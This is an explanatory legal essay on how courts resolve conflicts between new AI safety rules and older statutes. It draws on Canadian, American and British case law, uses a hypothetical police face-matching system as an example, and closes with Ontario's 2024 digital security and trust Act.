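# How new AI safety rules interact with older conflicting laws

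## What happens when an AI rule and an older law give opposite orders?

Existing laws already govern policing, public records, privacy, product safety, government purchasing and competition, and a legislature that passes a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) seldom repeals them. Many are sectoral laws, which cover one field such as medical devices or archives, and most of them predate the systems that the new rule covers.

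People can usually follow a new AI rule and an older law together. The two conflict when obeying one means breaking the other, or when one permits what the other forbids. If either law includes a clause for that situation, courts apply it. Otherwise, they use default rules of interpretation, which tend to work against new AI laws. Drafters of AI laws often try to avoid these defaults or, in some cases, to make sure that the older law wins.

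### How laws rank

A constitution outranks every other instrument in a national legal system. Statutes, which a legislature passes, rank second, followed by regulations, which a minister or agency makes under a power granted by statute. Directives, meaning instructions that a minister or central office sends to public bodies, rank below regulations. Internal policies, which an organisation writes for its own staff, rank last. A regulation can be challenged if it conflicts with the statute that authorises it. According to MLT Aikins' *Supreme Court of Canada addresses review of regulations and bylaws*, a law firm's account of rulings from 2024, Canadian judges presume a regulation valid unless the challenger shows that it is inconsistent with the statute's objective or mandate.

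*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that an EU regulation applies in every member state without national implementing measures and binds private companies as well as governments. An EU directive sets a result that member states must reach through their own laws. The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it outranks a national statute that contradicts it. But it has the same rank as the EU's data-protection regulation and many of its product-safety laws, so rank doesn't settle conflicts with them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as one layer among several that a company must obey at the same time.

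A statute overrides any contradictory AI policy that lacks statutory force. A minister or police chief has only the authority that the constitution and statutes allow, and cannot use it to cancel a statute. Suppose a policy tells a city department to publish how its algorithms work, and a statute orders the department to keep suppliers' trade secrets confidential. The staff must follow the statute, and the policy gives them no defence if they don't. A policy can, however, restrict what a statute permits but doesn't require. For example, a police chief may tell officers not to use a power they lawfully have, but the restriction lasts only until the chief changes the policy.

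A document's name is a poor guide to its legal rank, which depends on whether a statute authorizes it. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held in *Friends of the Oldman River Society v. Canada (Minister of Transport)* (1990), a case about a dam in Alberta, that a federal "Guidelines Order" on environmental assessment bound the ministers concerned.

Weak instruments can still be useful. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveyed 101 instruments and has a category for financial-sector "soft law that binds". It also reports, based on one expert interview, that Chile's national consumer agency recommended openness about AI and that industry at first resisted, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. A recommendation can have this effect when no statute conflicts with it.

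### When two laws really conflict

Two laws can cover the same conduct without conflicting. In *Lévis (City) v. Fraternité des policiers de Lévis Inc* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada recalled an old railway case. One law provided for expelling a passenger who did not pay the fare, and another provided only for a fine. A railway could apply both, so there was no conflict.

Organisations can often comply with overlapping AI rules at the same time. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts an American risk-management framework for AI to Canadian law, compared federal and provincial requirements and identified only two potential conflicts. An organisation could avoid one by using both internal governance and outside reviewers, and the other by applying the strictest requirement. The paper attributes the low count partly to how new provincial AI regulation is. It compared AI and privacy requirements,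 so it offers little evidence about what happens when an AI rule conflicts with a policing or archives law.

The *Lévis* case was harder. Danny Belleau, a municipal police officer in Quebec, pleaded guilty to several offences, including an assault on his wife. Quebec's Police Act required his dismissal unless he could prove specific circumstances that justified another penalty. The Cities and Towns Act, which covers municipal employees generally, disqualified him for five years and had no such exception. Four of the judges found a conflict because the Cities and Towns Act implicitly took away the exception that the Police Act explicitly allowed.

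Justices Deschamps and Fish disagreed, reasoning that a stricter rule does not conflict with a laxer one merely because both apply to the same person. Under their reading, an officer who proved specific circumstances would remain fit to be a police officer but would still lose the municipal job for five years. The same court's later wording also seems to define conflict narrowly. In *Thibodeau v. Air Canada* (2014), a dispute about French-language service on international flights, the court required provisions to be "incapable of standing together" for a conflict to exist. Alexi's *conflicts in the aircraft act*, a legal research note, reproduces the passage, which also repeats the test from *Lévis* that applying one provision must preclude applying the other, so it is unclear how much changed.

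This disagreement matters a lot for AI safety duties. If a permission and a prohibition are compatible, a police force with an old permission and a new AI duty must follow the stricter rule. If they conflict, one of them must give way, and it may well be the AI duty. A narrow definition of conflict therefore protects the newer, stricter rule.

There is less to argue about when obeying one law means breaking the other. If one statute orders an agency to destroy a record after thirty days and another orders it to keep the same record for six months, the agency cannot obey both.

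### The default rules, in order

Courts first try to read the two laws together. They presume that the legislature's laws are coherent, and they reject an interpretation that creates a conflict if another reasonable one avoids it. If that fails and one law ranks above the other, the higher-ranking law prevails.

Between laws of equal rank, two presumptions remain. The later law prevails over the earlier, because the legislature presumably knew the existing law when it passed the new one. The specific law prevails over the general, because otherwise the specific law would have no work left to do. In *Lévis* both presumptions favoured the Police Act, whose dismissal rule was newer and dealt specifically with police discipline. (Belleau lost his job anyway. The court held that his circumstances did not justify the exception.)

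The two presumptions usually favor different laws when an AI statute conflicts with an older one. The AI statute is later, but it is general, while the older law on police surveillance or medical records is specific. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the AI Act "pan-sectoral", meaning that it applies across industries.

An American case shows how courts can resolve a conflict between two laws. In 1934 Congress gave qualified American Indians a preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that deals with the tribes. In 1972 it banned racial discrimination in most federal employment and did not mention the preference. Non-Indian employees sued, arguing that the later law overrode the earlier one, and a lower court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). It held that a general statute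 does not override a specific one, "regardless of the priority of enactment", unless Congress clearly intended it to.

Someone who relies on a new AI law against an old police power is in much the same position as the employees, who relied on a later and broader statute that did not mention the older one. The court also had other evidence, since Congress had passed two more Indian preference laws only three months after the 1972 act. Few AI disputes will include such strong evidence, so under *Mancari* the older law is likely, but not certain, to prevail.

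The employees' argument relied on implied repeal, in which a later law displaces an older one that it contradicts but does not expressly repeal. Courts resist implied repeal partly because judges may not pick whichever of a legislature's laws they prefer. A legislature that means to end an old law can do so openly, and in *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018) the U.S. Supreme Court put a "heavy burden" on anyone who argues that one federal statute displaces another. Courts also try not to undo old compromises by accident. This concerned the majority in *Lévis*, because Quebec's legislature had added the exception in the Police Act after police associations objected that automatic dismissal could be unfair.

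According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, a later Congress may have to expressly repeal an earlier statute before its own law can take full effect. Canadian law is slightly more flexible. An opinion in *Century Services Inc. v. Canada* (2010), also excerpted by Alexi, accepts that a later general statute can override an earlier specific one if the later statute's language shows that the legislature intended this.

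None of these rules applies automatically. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), a briefing for the U.S. Congress, calls such rules presumptions and notes that they can conflict with one another. It can also be hard to tell which law is more specific. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) observes that special laws often borrow parts of the general law with modifications, so the two end up layered. And a law is specific only in relation to a particular question. The Police Act was the specific law in *Lévis* because the question was about discipline.

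### Clauses that replace the default rules

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can word a law to avoid the presumptions if it can anticipate the dispute. Disputes over AI laws are hard to anticipate because one statute may affect hospitals, police forces, schools and banks. Drafters therefore use general clauses as well as naming particular older laws. The sample wordings below are invented.

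| Clause | What it does | Sample wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paramountcy clause (or primacy clause) | Makes this law prevail over conflicting laws | "If this Act conflicts with another Act, this Act prevails." |
| Yielding clause | Makes another law prevail over this one | "If this Act conflicts with the Police Powers Act, that Act prevails." |
| Savings clause | Preserves named older laws, powers or rights | "Nothing in this Act limits a court's powers under the Evidence Act." |
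| Higher-protection clause | Makes the more protective provision prevail | "If this Act conflicts with another Act, the provision that better protects individuals prevails." |
| Deemed-compliance clause | Treats obeying one law as obeying another | "A manufacturer that keeps records under the Medical Devices Act satisfies section 12 of this Act." |
| Carve-out | Places a body, product or activity outside the law | "This Act does not apply to systems for national defence." |
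| Sunset clause | Ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it | "This Act expires on 31 December 2031 unless the legislature renews it." |
| Review clause | Orders an evaluation by a set date without ending the law | "The minister must evaluate this Act and publish the results by 1 June 2029." |
| Grandfathering clause | Exempts systems already in use or on sale | "This Act does not apply to a system that was in use before 1 August 2027." |

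EU legislation often words a savings clause as "without prejudice to" some other law. The related terms "paramountcy" and "preemption" cause confusion. Canadian lawyers also use "paramountcy" for the constitutional rule that federal law prevails over provincial law, which applies whether or not a statute contains a clause. Preemption is the American counterpart, in which federal law displaces state law. It often depends on a clause in the federal statute but can happen without one.

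Sunset, review and grandfathering clauses affect conflicts indirectly, by determining how long an AI duty lasts and which systems it covers. A duty that has expired or never applied to a system cannot override an older law.

### A police force buys a face-matching system

Suppose a city police force buys face-matching software, which compares a face in camera footage with stored photographs and returns likely matches. A new AI rule requires the force to notify the public, have a person review each match before officers act on it, and keep the system's logs for six months.

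Three older laws apply too. A police powers act allows covert surveillance with a judge's approval. A surveillance records act requires police to destroy those records after thirty days. A purchasing act requires the city to choose the cheapest bid that meets its published specification. The AI rule has no clause about other laws.

The first case is a rule that is only an interior ministry policy. The thirty-day limit is a statutory order, so it overrides the six-month log requirement wherever both cover the same data. The force can still comply with the notice duty, because the police powers act permits covert use but does not require it. But the force can also drop the policy, and a resident whose face the system scanned would probably have little basis for a court challenge. No older law conflicts with the human review requirement, but it too lasts only while the ministry keeps the policy.

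If the rule is instead a statute from the same legislature that passed the older laws, human review applies in full. The effect of the notice duty depends on its wording. If it requires only "public notice", a court will probably read the laws together so that both stand. The force would then publish the fact that it uses face matching but keep particular operations secret, and the public would learn much less than the drafters may have hoped.

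If the statute clearly requires a sign at every camera, that reading fails. Under the approach of Justices Deschamps and Fish, the force would have to satisfy both laws, so it could not match faces covertly. Under the majority's approach, the two laws conflict, and the reasoning in *Mancari* would favour the older and more specific police powers act. The sign requirement would still apply to open use, because in *Lévis* the losing provision was displaced only where the two overlapped.

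The logs are the hardest part. If a log holds only times, operators and match scores, the force can destroy the images after thirty days and keep the log for six months. If the log identifies the people whom the system matched, it may itself be a surveillance record, and then obeying one statute breaks the other. A court could treat either statute as the more specific one, because the older act deals specifically with police surveillance and the AI statute specifically with AI logs. The fact that the AI statute is later might tip the balance. If the older act had instead required police to keep records for at least two years, the force could obey both statutes by keeping everything for two years.

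The city can also avoid a conflict between the purchasing act and the AI statute by writing logging and a human-review step into the specification before it invites bids. Otherwise, it may have to buy a cheaper system that cannot produce the logs. This would not force the city to break the law, because no law in the example requires the force to switch that system on, but the city would have bought a system it cannot use.

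All of this assumes that somebody takes the conflict to court. Until then, the default rules are applied by the police force's own lawyers, whose client has an interest in the answer. People whom the police scan covertly rarely find out, so judges are least likely to examine the notice duty, even though it is the duty most at risk from the older law.

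## How have courts read the clauses that settle such conflicts?

Courts usually apply a clause that ranks one law above another. Most disputes are about the clause's scope, such as whether it covers later laws. None of the cases below involves AI, but AI statutes use the same kinds of clause, and judges will interpret them in light of these rulings.

### "Notwithstanding" clauses

American drafters usually write a paramountcy clause with the word "notwithstanding", which means "in spite of". The leading ruling on the word concerns a contract. Under the federal Section 8 programme, private landlords let homes to poorer tenants, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid part of an agreed rent. The contracts adjusted that rent every year by a formula, but provided that, notwithstanding any other provisions, the adjustments must not create "material differences" from the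 rents of comparable homes outside the programme. HUD compared the rents, concluded that the formula had pushed some above market level, and limited the increases. In 1989 Congress passed a statute confirming that HUD could make such comparisons, and the landlords argued that it had taken away a contractual right.

The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the landlords in *Cisneros v. Alpine Ridge Group* (1993). It held that the word "notwithstanding" made the cap override the formula, so the landlords had never had an unconditional right to the formula's result. The justices added that federal appeals courts read similar wording in statutes the same way.

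In one of those appeals cases, *Crowley Caribbean Transport, Inc. v. United States of America* (1989), a disaster-aid statute with a "notwithstanding" clause conflicted with the Cargo Preference Act, an older law that reserves part of the government's cargo for American ships. A shipping company argued that the aid statute lifted only some of the older Act's requirements. The judges rejected that reading because it required adding a qualification that Congress had not written.

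A clause saying that one provision applies "notwithstanding" another settles only which of them prevails in a conflict. *NLRB v. SW General* (2017) concerned a law on who may temporarily fill a vacant federal office. By default, the departed officer's first assistant takes over, but other provisions let the president choose someone else. A separate provision bars many people from serving temporarily while they are the nominee for the permanent job, "notwithstanding" the first-assistant provision. The National Labor Relations Board argued that because Congress had named only the first-assistant provision, the bar did not apply to the president's other choices. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that such a clause "just shows which of two or more provisions prevails" when they conflict (quoted in Borel, 2017, *Interpretation of a statute*). The bar applied to all temporary officers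 because its own wording covered them all.

A clause that makes an AI statute prevail over a named policing law does not imply that every other law prevails over the statute. But the clause also gives the statute no priority over laws it doesn't name, and the default rules govern those conflicts.

It is less clear whether "any other provision of law" includes later laws. The court in *Crowley* did not have to decide this, because the aid statute was the later one, but it cited its own ruling from the previous year, which had rejected the argument that a "notwithstanding" clause excludes later laws. An opinion in *Winters v. Ridley*, a District of Columbia parole case, describes an earlier decision that went the other way. The local murder statute allowed parole only after twenty years, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and the earlier court read those words as covering only the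 law in force when they were enacted. Adding "whether enacted before or after this Act" would remove this ambiguity, but it would not settle whether one legislature can restrain the next.

### Canadian human rights codes

Canadian judges have put some statutes above others even without a clause requiring it. By the early 1980s, five provinces had paramountcy clauses in their human rights laws, according to *Survey of Anti-Discrimination Law* (Juriansz, 1984). British Columbia did not, and *Insurance Corporation of British Columbia v. Heerspink* (1982) involved both its human rights code and an insurance statute.

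In 1975 a newspaper reported that Robert Heerspink, who owned two insured houses, would stand trial for trafficking in marijuana. The Insurance Corporation cancelled his cover without giving a reason. Under a condition that the Insurance Act wrote into every fire policy, the insurer could cancel the policy on fifteen days' notice by registered mail. The Human Rights Code, passed thirteen years after that condition, forbade anyone to deny a service customarily available to the public "unless reasonable cause exists".

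The first judge to rule on the conflict applied the default rule that the specific law prevails over the general, and the insurer won. The province's Court of Appeal reversed, holding that the two provisions could stand together. In the Supreme Court of Canada nine judges split three ways:

- Justice Ritchie and two colleagues agreed with the Court of Appeal. The insurer kept its right to cancel, but only where it had reasonable cause.
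- Justice Martland and two colleagues would have sided with the insurer. Heerspink had received the service, namely a policy, and the insurer had then used a contractual right to end it.
- Justice Lamer and two colleagues accepted Ritchie's reasons and went further. A human rights code, Lamer wrote, prevails over every other law except the constitution unless the legislature provides otherwise in "express and unequivocal language". The rule favouring specific laws does not apply to it.

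Juriansz thinks the laws obviously conflicted, since the Insurance Act gave an unqualified right and the Code took it away. On this view, Ritchie gave the Code primacy without admitting it, and Martland did the same for the Insurance Act by reading "service" narrowly. That seems right. It also shows that judges have a lot of room to settle a conflict by defining one word when no clause ranks the laws.

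Three years later the court unanimously adopted Lamer's position in *Winnipeg School Division No. 1 v. Craton* (1985). A Manitoba school board had retired a teacher at sixty-five in compliance with the Public Schools Act, but the Human Rights Act of 1974 prohibited age discrimination. The retirement provision predated the Human Rights Act, but it looked like the later law because the province had re-enacted it unchanged in a general consolidation of its statutes in 1980. The court held that such a consolidation does not make a provision new, so the Human Rights Act was the later law and prevailed under the ordinary rules.

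Justice McIntyre then added that human rights legislation would have prevailed in any event, and that a legislature can create exceptions to it only by "clear legislative pronouncement". The decision did not depend on this statement, as Juriansz (1987) points out in *Recent Developments in Canadian Law*, but a unanimous top court had in practice resolved the question.

An AI statute probably would not have the same status. Lamer's reasoning depends on the law being a comprehensive statement of people's human rights, which a duty to keep logs is not. If a police face-matching system misidentifies someone because of race, that person might do better to complain under a human rights code, which outranks older police statutes, than under an AI act, which may not.

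A law that takes priority over others can still be limited by its own exceptions. In 1978 Canadian National Railways required everyone at its Toronto coach yard to wear a hard hat. Bhinder, a Sikh electrician, could not wear one over his turban for religious reasons. He lost his job and complained of discrimination. Federal workplace-safety law supported the railway, and one judge in the Federal Court of Appeal wrote that where safety is at stake "there can be no paramountcy with respect to Human Rights". In the Supreme Court in 1985, Chief Justice Dickson, dissenting, would have applied the Human Rights Act even if safety law required the hat. The majority held that the hard-hat rule fell within the Act's own exemption for genuine occupational requirements, so it did not have to rank the two laws.

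Juriansz also writes that the boards that hear human rights complaints can compensate a person for discrimination, but cannot make a conflicting statute inoperative for everyone or order a department to pay a statutory benefit to people the statute excludes. An AI law could have a similar weakness if the regulator that hears complaints lacks a court's power to set aside another statute.

### Can a clause restrain later legislatures?

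In the 1930s, British courts refused to let a clause in an older Act override a later one. A 1919 Act set rules for compensating landowners after compulsory purchase, and provided that other Acts authorising such purchases would have no effect "so far as inconsistent with this Act". The Housing Act 1925 calculated compensation for slum clearance differently. Owners relied on the 1919 clause and lost in 1932 and again in 1934. Lord Justice Maugham, one of the judges, explained that Parliament cannot bind itself as to the form of later legislation, so it cannot prevent a later statute on the same subject from repealing an earlier one by implication.

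Sixty-eight years later, the Queen's Bench Division found a way around this in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002). Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer, priced bananas by the pound and weighed them on scales that showed only imperial units. The Weights and Measures Act 1985 originally allowed this, but in 1994 ministers amended it to follow European metric rules. They used a power in the European Communities Act 1972, which gave European law effect in the United Kingdom. Thoburn and four other traders argued that the 1985 Act had impliedly repealed that power for pounds and ounces.

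Lord Justice Laws first rejected this argument because a power to amend future statutes does not contradict a future statute, just as a power to edit a document does not contradict its text. That was enough to decide the appeals. In case he was wrong, he also distinguished ordinary statutes from "constitutional" ones, which shape the relationship between citizen and state in some general way or alter fundamental rights. A later Act can displace a constitutional statute only by express words, or by words so specific that no other conclusion is possible. His examples included Magna Carta, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the 1972 Act.

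The law report lists this ranking as part of what the court held. Green (2023), a legal blogger, counters that the outcome did not depend on it and calls the idea "flapdoodle" because it lets judges choose which of Parliament's Acts to protect. But *Constitutional Statutes* argues that the category is part of the law because judges, legislators and ministers have since accepted it.

The UK Supreme Court applied such a clause in *Re Allister* (2023) without settling how Parliament can override constitutional statutes. Article VI of the 1800 Acts of Union put trade from Northern Ireland on an equal footing with trade from Great Britain, and the Brexit withdrawal agreement was partly inconsistent with that. The 2018 Act that gave the agreement effect, as amended in 2020, provides that "every enactment" has effect subject to the agreement. The challengers argued that Parliament had to mention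 the Acts of Union by name because they were constitutional statutes. The court called this debate "academic" because Parliament had expressly said which provision prevails. The judges also stressed that Article VI lost effect only in part and only while the agreement applied, according to *The Northern Ireland Protocol in the Supreme Court* (2023).

According to Majewski (2023), a clause of this kind makes the idea of constitutional statutes unnecessary in *Re Allister*. Majewski reasons that if one Act makes something lawful and a later Act makes it unlawful, the two contradict each other. If the first Act also provides that all other Acts are subject to it, the law is odd but no longer contradictory, because the reader knows which rule to follow. The ranking clause itself contradicts nothing, so no later Act can impliedly repeal it.

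But the 1919 Act also contained a ranking clause, and the Court of Appeal let a later Act override it. If Majewski is right about the logic, it's hard to see why the landowners lost. *Re Allister* doesn't settle the matter either, because the Acts of Union were two centuries older than the clause that displaced them, although the judges described the clause as covering enactments "whenever passed or made". A paramountcy clause in a British AI statute would prevail over the policing and records laws already in force, but it is much less certain to prevail over a contradictory law passed five years later.

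### Savings clauses in the car-safety cases

Two American cases about the same savings clause came out in opposite ways.

In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and Geier sued Honda under D.C. tort law, arguing that the lack of an airbag made the design defective. The federal safety standard for that model year required manufacturers to fit "passive restraints", such as airbags or automatic belts, in at least 10 per cent of their cars, and Honda had complied. One clause of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 barred states from imposing a safety standard that differed from the federal one on the same aspect of performance. Another, the savings clause, provided that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

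In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda. Justice Breyer's majority opinion held that because the savings clause preserved common-law liability, the ban on differing state standards could not cover every tort suit. But the clause did not exempt suits from the ordinary principle that state law gives way when it obstructs a federal objective. Breyer reasoned that its wording stops a company from claiming automatic exemption because it met the federal standard, but does not deal with a suit that would undermine the standard itself. This suit would have done so, because the Department of Transportation had deliberately phased in the requirement and left manufacturers a choice of devices to lower costs, encourage better designs and win over a sceptical public. A tort duty to fit an airbag in every such car would have removed that choice.

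Justice Stevens and three other justices dissented. They thought the savings clause plainly preserved Geier's claim, and that the department's wish for a variety of devices appeared mainly in its explanations of the standard, not in the standard itself.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) involved a later version of the same standard, which required lap-and-shoulder belts in the outer rear seats but let manufacturers choose between those and lap belts alone for inner seats. Thanh Williamson died in a collision while sitting in an inner seat of a Mazda minivan that had only a lap belt. Mazda argued that, as in *Geier*, the suit would take away a choice that federal law had given it. All eight participating justices disagreed. The department had left the choice open mainly because it judged that shoulder belts in those seats would cost too much for the benefit, and it had no particular interest in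 preserving a mix of belt types. Breyer wrote in substance that if every such cost judgment displaced state law, every federal minimum would become a maximum.

So the result depended less on the clause than on the regulator's reasons for giving manufacturers an option. Justice Thomas, who agreed with the outcome in *Williamson*, objected to this approach. He thought the savings clause answered the question by itself, and that the court should not search old agency papers for the purposes behind a rule. The objection has force, since a reader cannot tell from the clause which suits survive.

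The same problem would arise if a national AI law let developers choose among several safety testing methods and preserved common-law liability in the 1966 wording. A suit over a developer's chosen method would survive if the regulator had merely declined to require the strictest method, but might fail if the regulator had wanted developers to try different ones. To preserve all such suits, drafters would need to state that the suits survive even if they frustrate a federal objective.

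### New protective duties and older orders

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 had no clause ranking it against other laws. Its strength came from the breadth of Section 7, which required federal agencies to ensure that actions "authorized, funded, or carried out" by them did not jeopardise an endangered species.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist discovered a fish called the snail darter in the stretch of river the dam would flood, and the government listed it as endangered in 1975. By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the dam was almost finished, at a cost of more than $100 million. Congress had kept funding it every year, and committee reports showed that some members wanted it completed regardless of the effect on the fish.

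The court stopped the dam by six votes to three in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). Chief Justice Burger found no exception in section 7 for projects already under way, and held that the annual funding laws didn't displace that section. Courts resist implied repeal, especially by funding laws, because legislators vote on these assuming the money will go to lawful purposes. Committee reports could not change that, since Congress as a whole had not enacted them.

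Congress soon undid this victory. It first created a committee that could grant exemptions, but the committee refused one for Tellico. In 1979 Congress attached a provision to a spending bill directing the TVA to finish the dam "notwithstanding" the Endangered Species Act "or any other law", wording that left nothing for a court to interpret.

*Flint Ridge Development Co. v. Scenic Rivers Association of Oklahoma* (1976) had reached the opposite result. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions "to the fullest extent possible". A 1968 law on land sales required developers to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The statement took effect automatically after thirty days unless it was incomplete or inaccurate on its face. Environmental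 groups wanted HUD to study the effects of a housing development near a scenic river before letting the statement take effect.

No justice dissented from the ruling that HUD did not have to prepare an environmental study. HUD could not produce one in thirty days, and the 1968 law gave it no power to delay the date for that purpose. Justice Marshall wrote that the environmental law "must give way" where there is a "clear and unavoidable conflict in statutory authority". The words "to the fullest extent possible" require a great deal of an agency that has any freedom to comply, but they excuse one that has none.

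The harder case is *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007). The Clean Water Act of 1972 provides that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall approve" a state's request to take over water-pollution permits if the state meets nine criteria, none of which concerns wildlife. Arizona applied in 2002. Because section 7 binds only federal agencies, federal wildlife officials worried that developers' permit applications would no longer trigger the federal review that protects species after a transfer. The EPA approved the transfer, and conservation groups sued.

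The Clean Water Act required the EPA to approve Arizona's application if it met nine criteria, while section 7 required the EPA to make sure that its actions did not put species in jeopardy. The court ruled for the EPA by five votes to four. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that applying section 7 to this decision would in effect add a tenth criterion to the Clean Water Act's list, partly repealing the older statute by implication, which courts avoid. Section 7 had to have some limit, and the wildlife agencies had already set one in a regulation, under which their rules "apply to all actions in which there is discretionary Federal involvement or control". The majority deferred to this regulation and read it to mean that section 7 covers only discretionary actions. Section 7 therefore did not apply, because the EPA had no discretion to refuse once Arizona met the nine criteria.

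The majority could leave *TVA v. Hill* standing because no law had ordered the TVA to build the dam. Congress had only made money available, so the decision to finish it was discretionary.

Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, answered that section 7 refers to "any action" and that the court in *TVA v. Hill* had refused to read exceptions into it. The regulation confirms that section 7 applies to discretionary actions, but it does not include the word "only." In Stevens's view, the two statutes did not really force a choice. The EPA could have consulted the wildlife agencies, looked for alternatives within its powers, and negotiated protections into the agreement it signs with any state taking over permits. If all of that had failed, the exemption committee that Congress created after Tellico could have dealt with any remaining conflict.

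The dissent reads the text better, because the word "discretionary" appears nowhere in section 7 and the majority relied on an agency's reading to put it there. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, but left in place earlier decisions that had relied on such deference. The discretionary-acts limit therefore remains the law for section 7, but a lawyer who wanted to extend it to an AI statute would have to argue for it without the deference that helped the majority in 2007.

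A lot then depends on how much discretion is enough. In *Karuk Tribe of California v. U.S. Forest Service* (2012), a federal appeals court held that officials had to consult on endangered fish before letting small gold-mining operations go ahead, because they had the power to influence the mining to help the fish. The miners' statutory right to be on the land did not make the officials' decision mandatory.

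Under this limit, only some of the AI rule's duties would apply to the police force from the first section. The police powers act permits but does not require covert face matching, so the notice duty would apply, as section 7 did to the TVA. The duty to keep logs would not cover records that the surveillance records act orders the force to destroy. The purchasing act most closely resembles the Clean Water Act. A new safety test applied when the city chooses a bid would be like a tenth criterion, although the city could still put the test into its specification, over which it has discretion.

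Drafters of an AI safety law can prevent this result by stating that the duty applies "whether or not another law requires the action". Congress included no such language in section 7 in 1973, and the older mandate prevailed even though it was no more specific about wildlife than section 7 was about water permits.

### "Consistent with applicable law"

Presidents often direct federal agencies through executive orders, which nearly always contain a phrase such as "consistent with applicable law" or "to the extent permitted by law". An executive order cannot override a statute even without this phrase, but the phrase has mattered in court because it changes how easily someone can challenge the order.

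In 2001 President George W. Bush barred agencies from requiring or forbidding contractors on federally funded construction to sign certain agreements with unions. Unions sued and won an injunction. A federal appeals court lifted it in *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), partly because the order applied only "to the extent permitted by law". The court reasoned that agencies had to carry out the order unless a statute forbade it, in which case the president had told them to follow the statute. It held that the possibility of an agency misjudging its powers did not justify blocking the whole order in advance.

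A 2017 order by President Trump directed officials to make "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, ineligible for federal grants. Congress had not authorised the executive to withhold the money, but the government argued that the order could not be unlawful because it told officials to act consistently with law. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a divided appeals court replied that this argument would prevent courts from ever reviewing an order containing that phrase. The general phrase could not save the order because officials could not follow the order's specific instruction without breaking the law.

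The two cases differ in whether the order left the agencies anything lawful to do, as Bush's order did for most of them. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025), when it let agencies continue planning under a 2025 order on mass layoffs of federal staff. Justice Sotomayor, who had often voted against the administration, agreed with that step because the order told agencies to plan "consistent with applicable law" and the plans themselves were not yet before the court.

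In an executive order that imposes safety duties, the phrase "consistent with applicable law" makes those duties yield to other laws without naming the laws. Suppose a president orders agencies to test every AI system before using it, consistent with applicable law. If a procurement officer believes that a purchasing statute rules out the test, the officer should skip it under the order. People outside the government cannot easily contest that belief, because executive orders usually also provide that they create no rights enforceable in court. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained both provisions. Until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, an agency that misread a statute as forbidding a safety step risked a rebuke from the White House but no lawsuit to enforce the order.

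## Which AI laws give way to other laws by design?

A president's order on AI has to give way to statutes, but a legislature can choose whether its AI law gives way to other laws. Ontario and South Korea both included clauses in their AI statutes that make them do so. Ontario's clause is broader, but the AI duties in its Act don't yet bind anyone.

### Ontario's Act

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* covers public bodies such as ministries, municipalities, hospitals, school boards and children's aid societies. Sections 5 to 8 deal with AI.

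Section 5 requires a public body to tell the public about its use of AI, set up an accountability framework, manage the risks, follow any prescribed requirements and avoid any prohibited use. Section 6 adds that a person must oversee the system. But both sections apply only to "prescribed" bodies in "prescribed" circumstances, so nobody can breach them until a regulation names a body and a circumstance. Section 7 lets the provincial cabinet make these regulations and exempt bodies from the duty to inform the public. Section 8 lets the responsible minister set technical standards.

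These sections have formally been in force since 29 January 2025, when the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 into effect. The first regulations followed on 1 July 2026, but neither of the two listed on the Government of Ontario's guidance page, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, deals with AI. One requires hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to assess their cyber security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The other requires school boards to tell families when they share a student's personal data with outside software. *SCITUS*, the Canadian comparison of AI rules from July 2026, describes the AI provisions as still awaiting regulations. In September 2026, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), still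 presented them as powers to make rules.

Ministries and provincial agencies have a separate Responsible Use of AI Directive. It doesn't bind city governments or school boards, though they can adopt its principles voluntarily.

Once AI regulations exist, section 14 determines which law prevails in a conflict. If anything in the Act, or in a regulation or directive under it, conflicts with another Act or regulation, "the provision in the other Act or regulation prevails". Normally a statute outranks a regulation, but under section 14 a regulation made under any other Ontario statute prevails over the AI statute itself. A government that found an AI duty inconvenient for the police could therefore make a policing regulation that requires the opposite, without asking the legislature to amend the duty, provided that a policing statute gave it the power.

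The Act doesn't define "conflict", so the disagreement in *Lévis* matters even more here. If a policing regulation that merely permits secret use of AI counts as conflicting with a duty to inform the public, section 14 cancels the duty, even though the AI law is the later statute.

Section 13 also weakens the duties by providing that a breach of this Act does not affect the validity of any decision, policy or regulation. Courts can often set aside a government decision if the official ignored a statutory requirement, but a breach of this Act would not be grounds for doing so. If a regulation required a person to check an AI system's recommendation before an agency cut someone's benefits, and the agency skipped the check, the cut would stand as far as this Act is concerned. The claimant could still argue that the process was unfair or discriminatory under other law.

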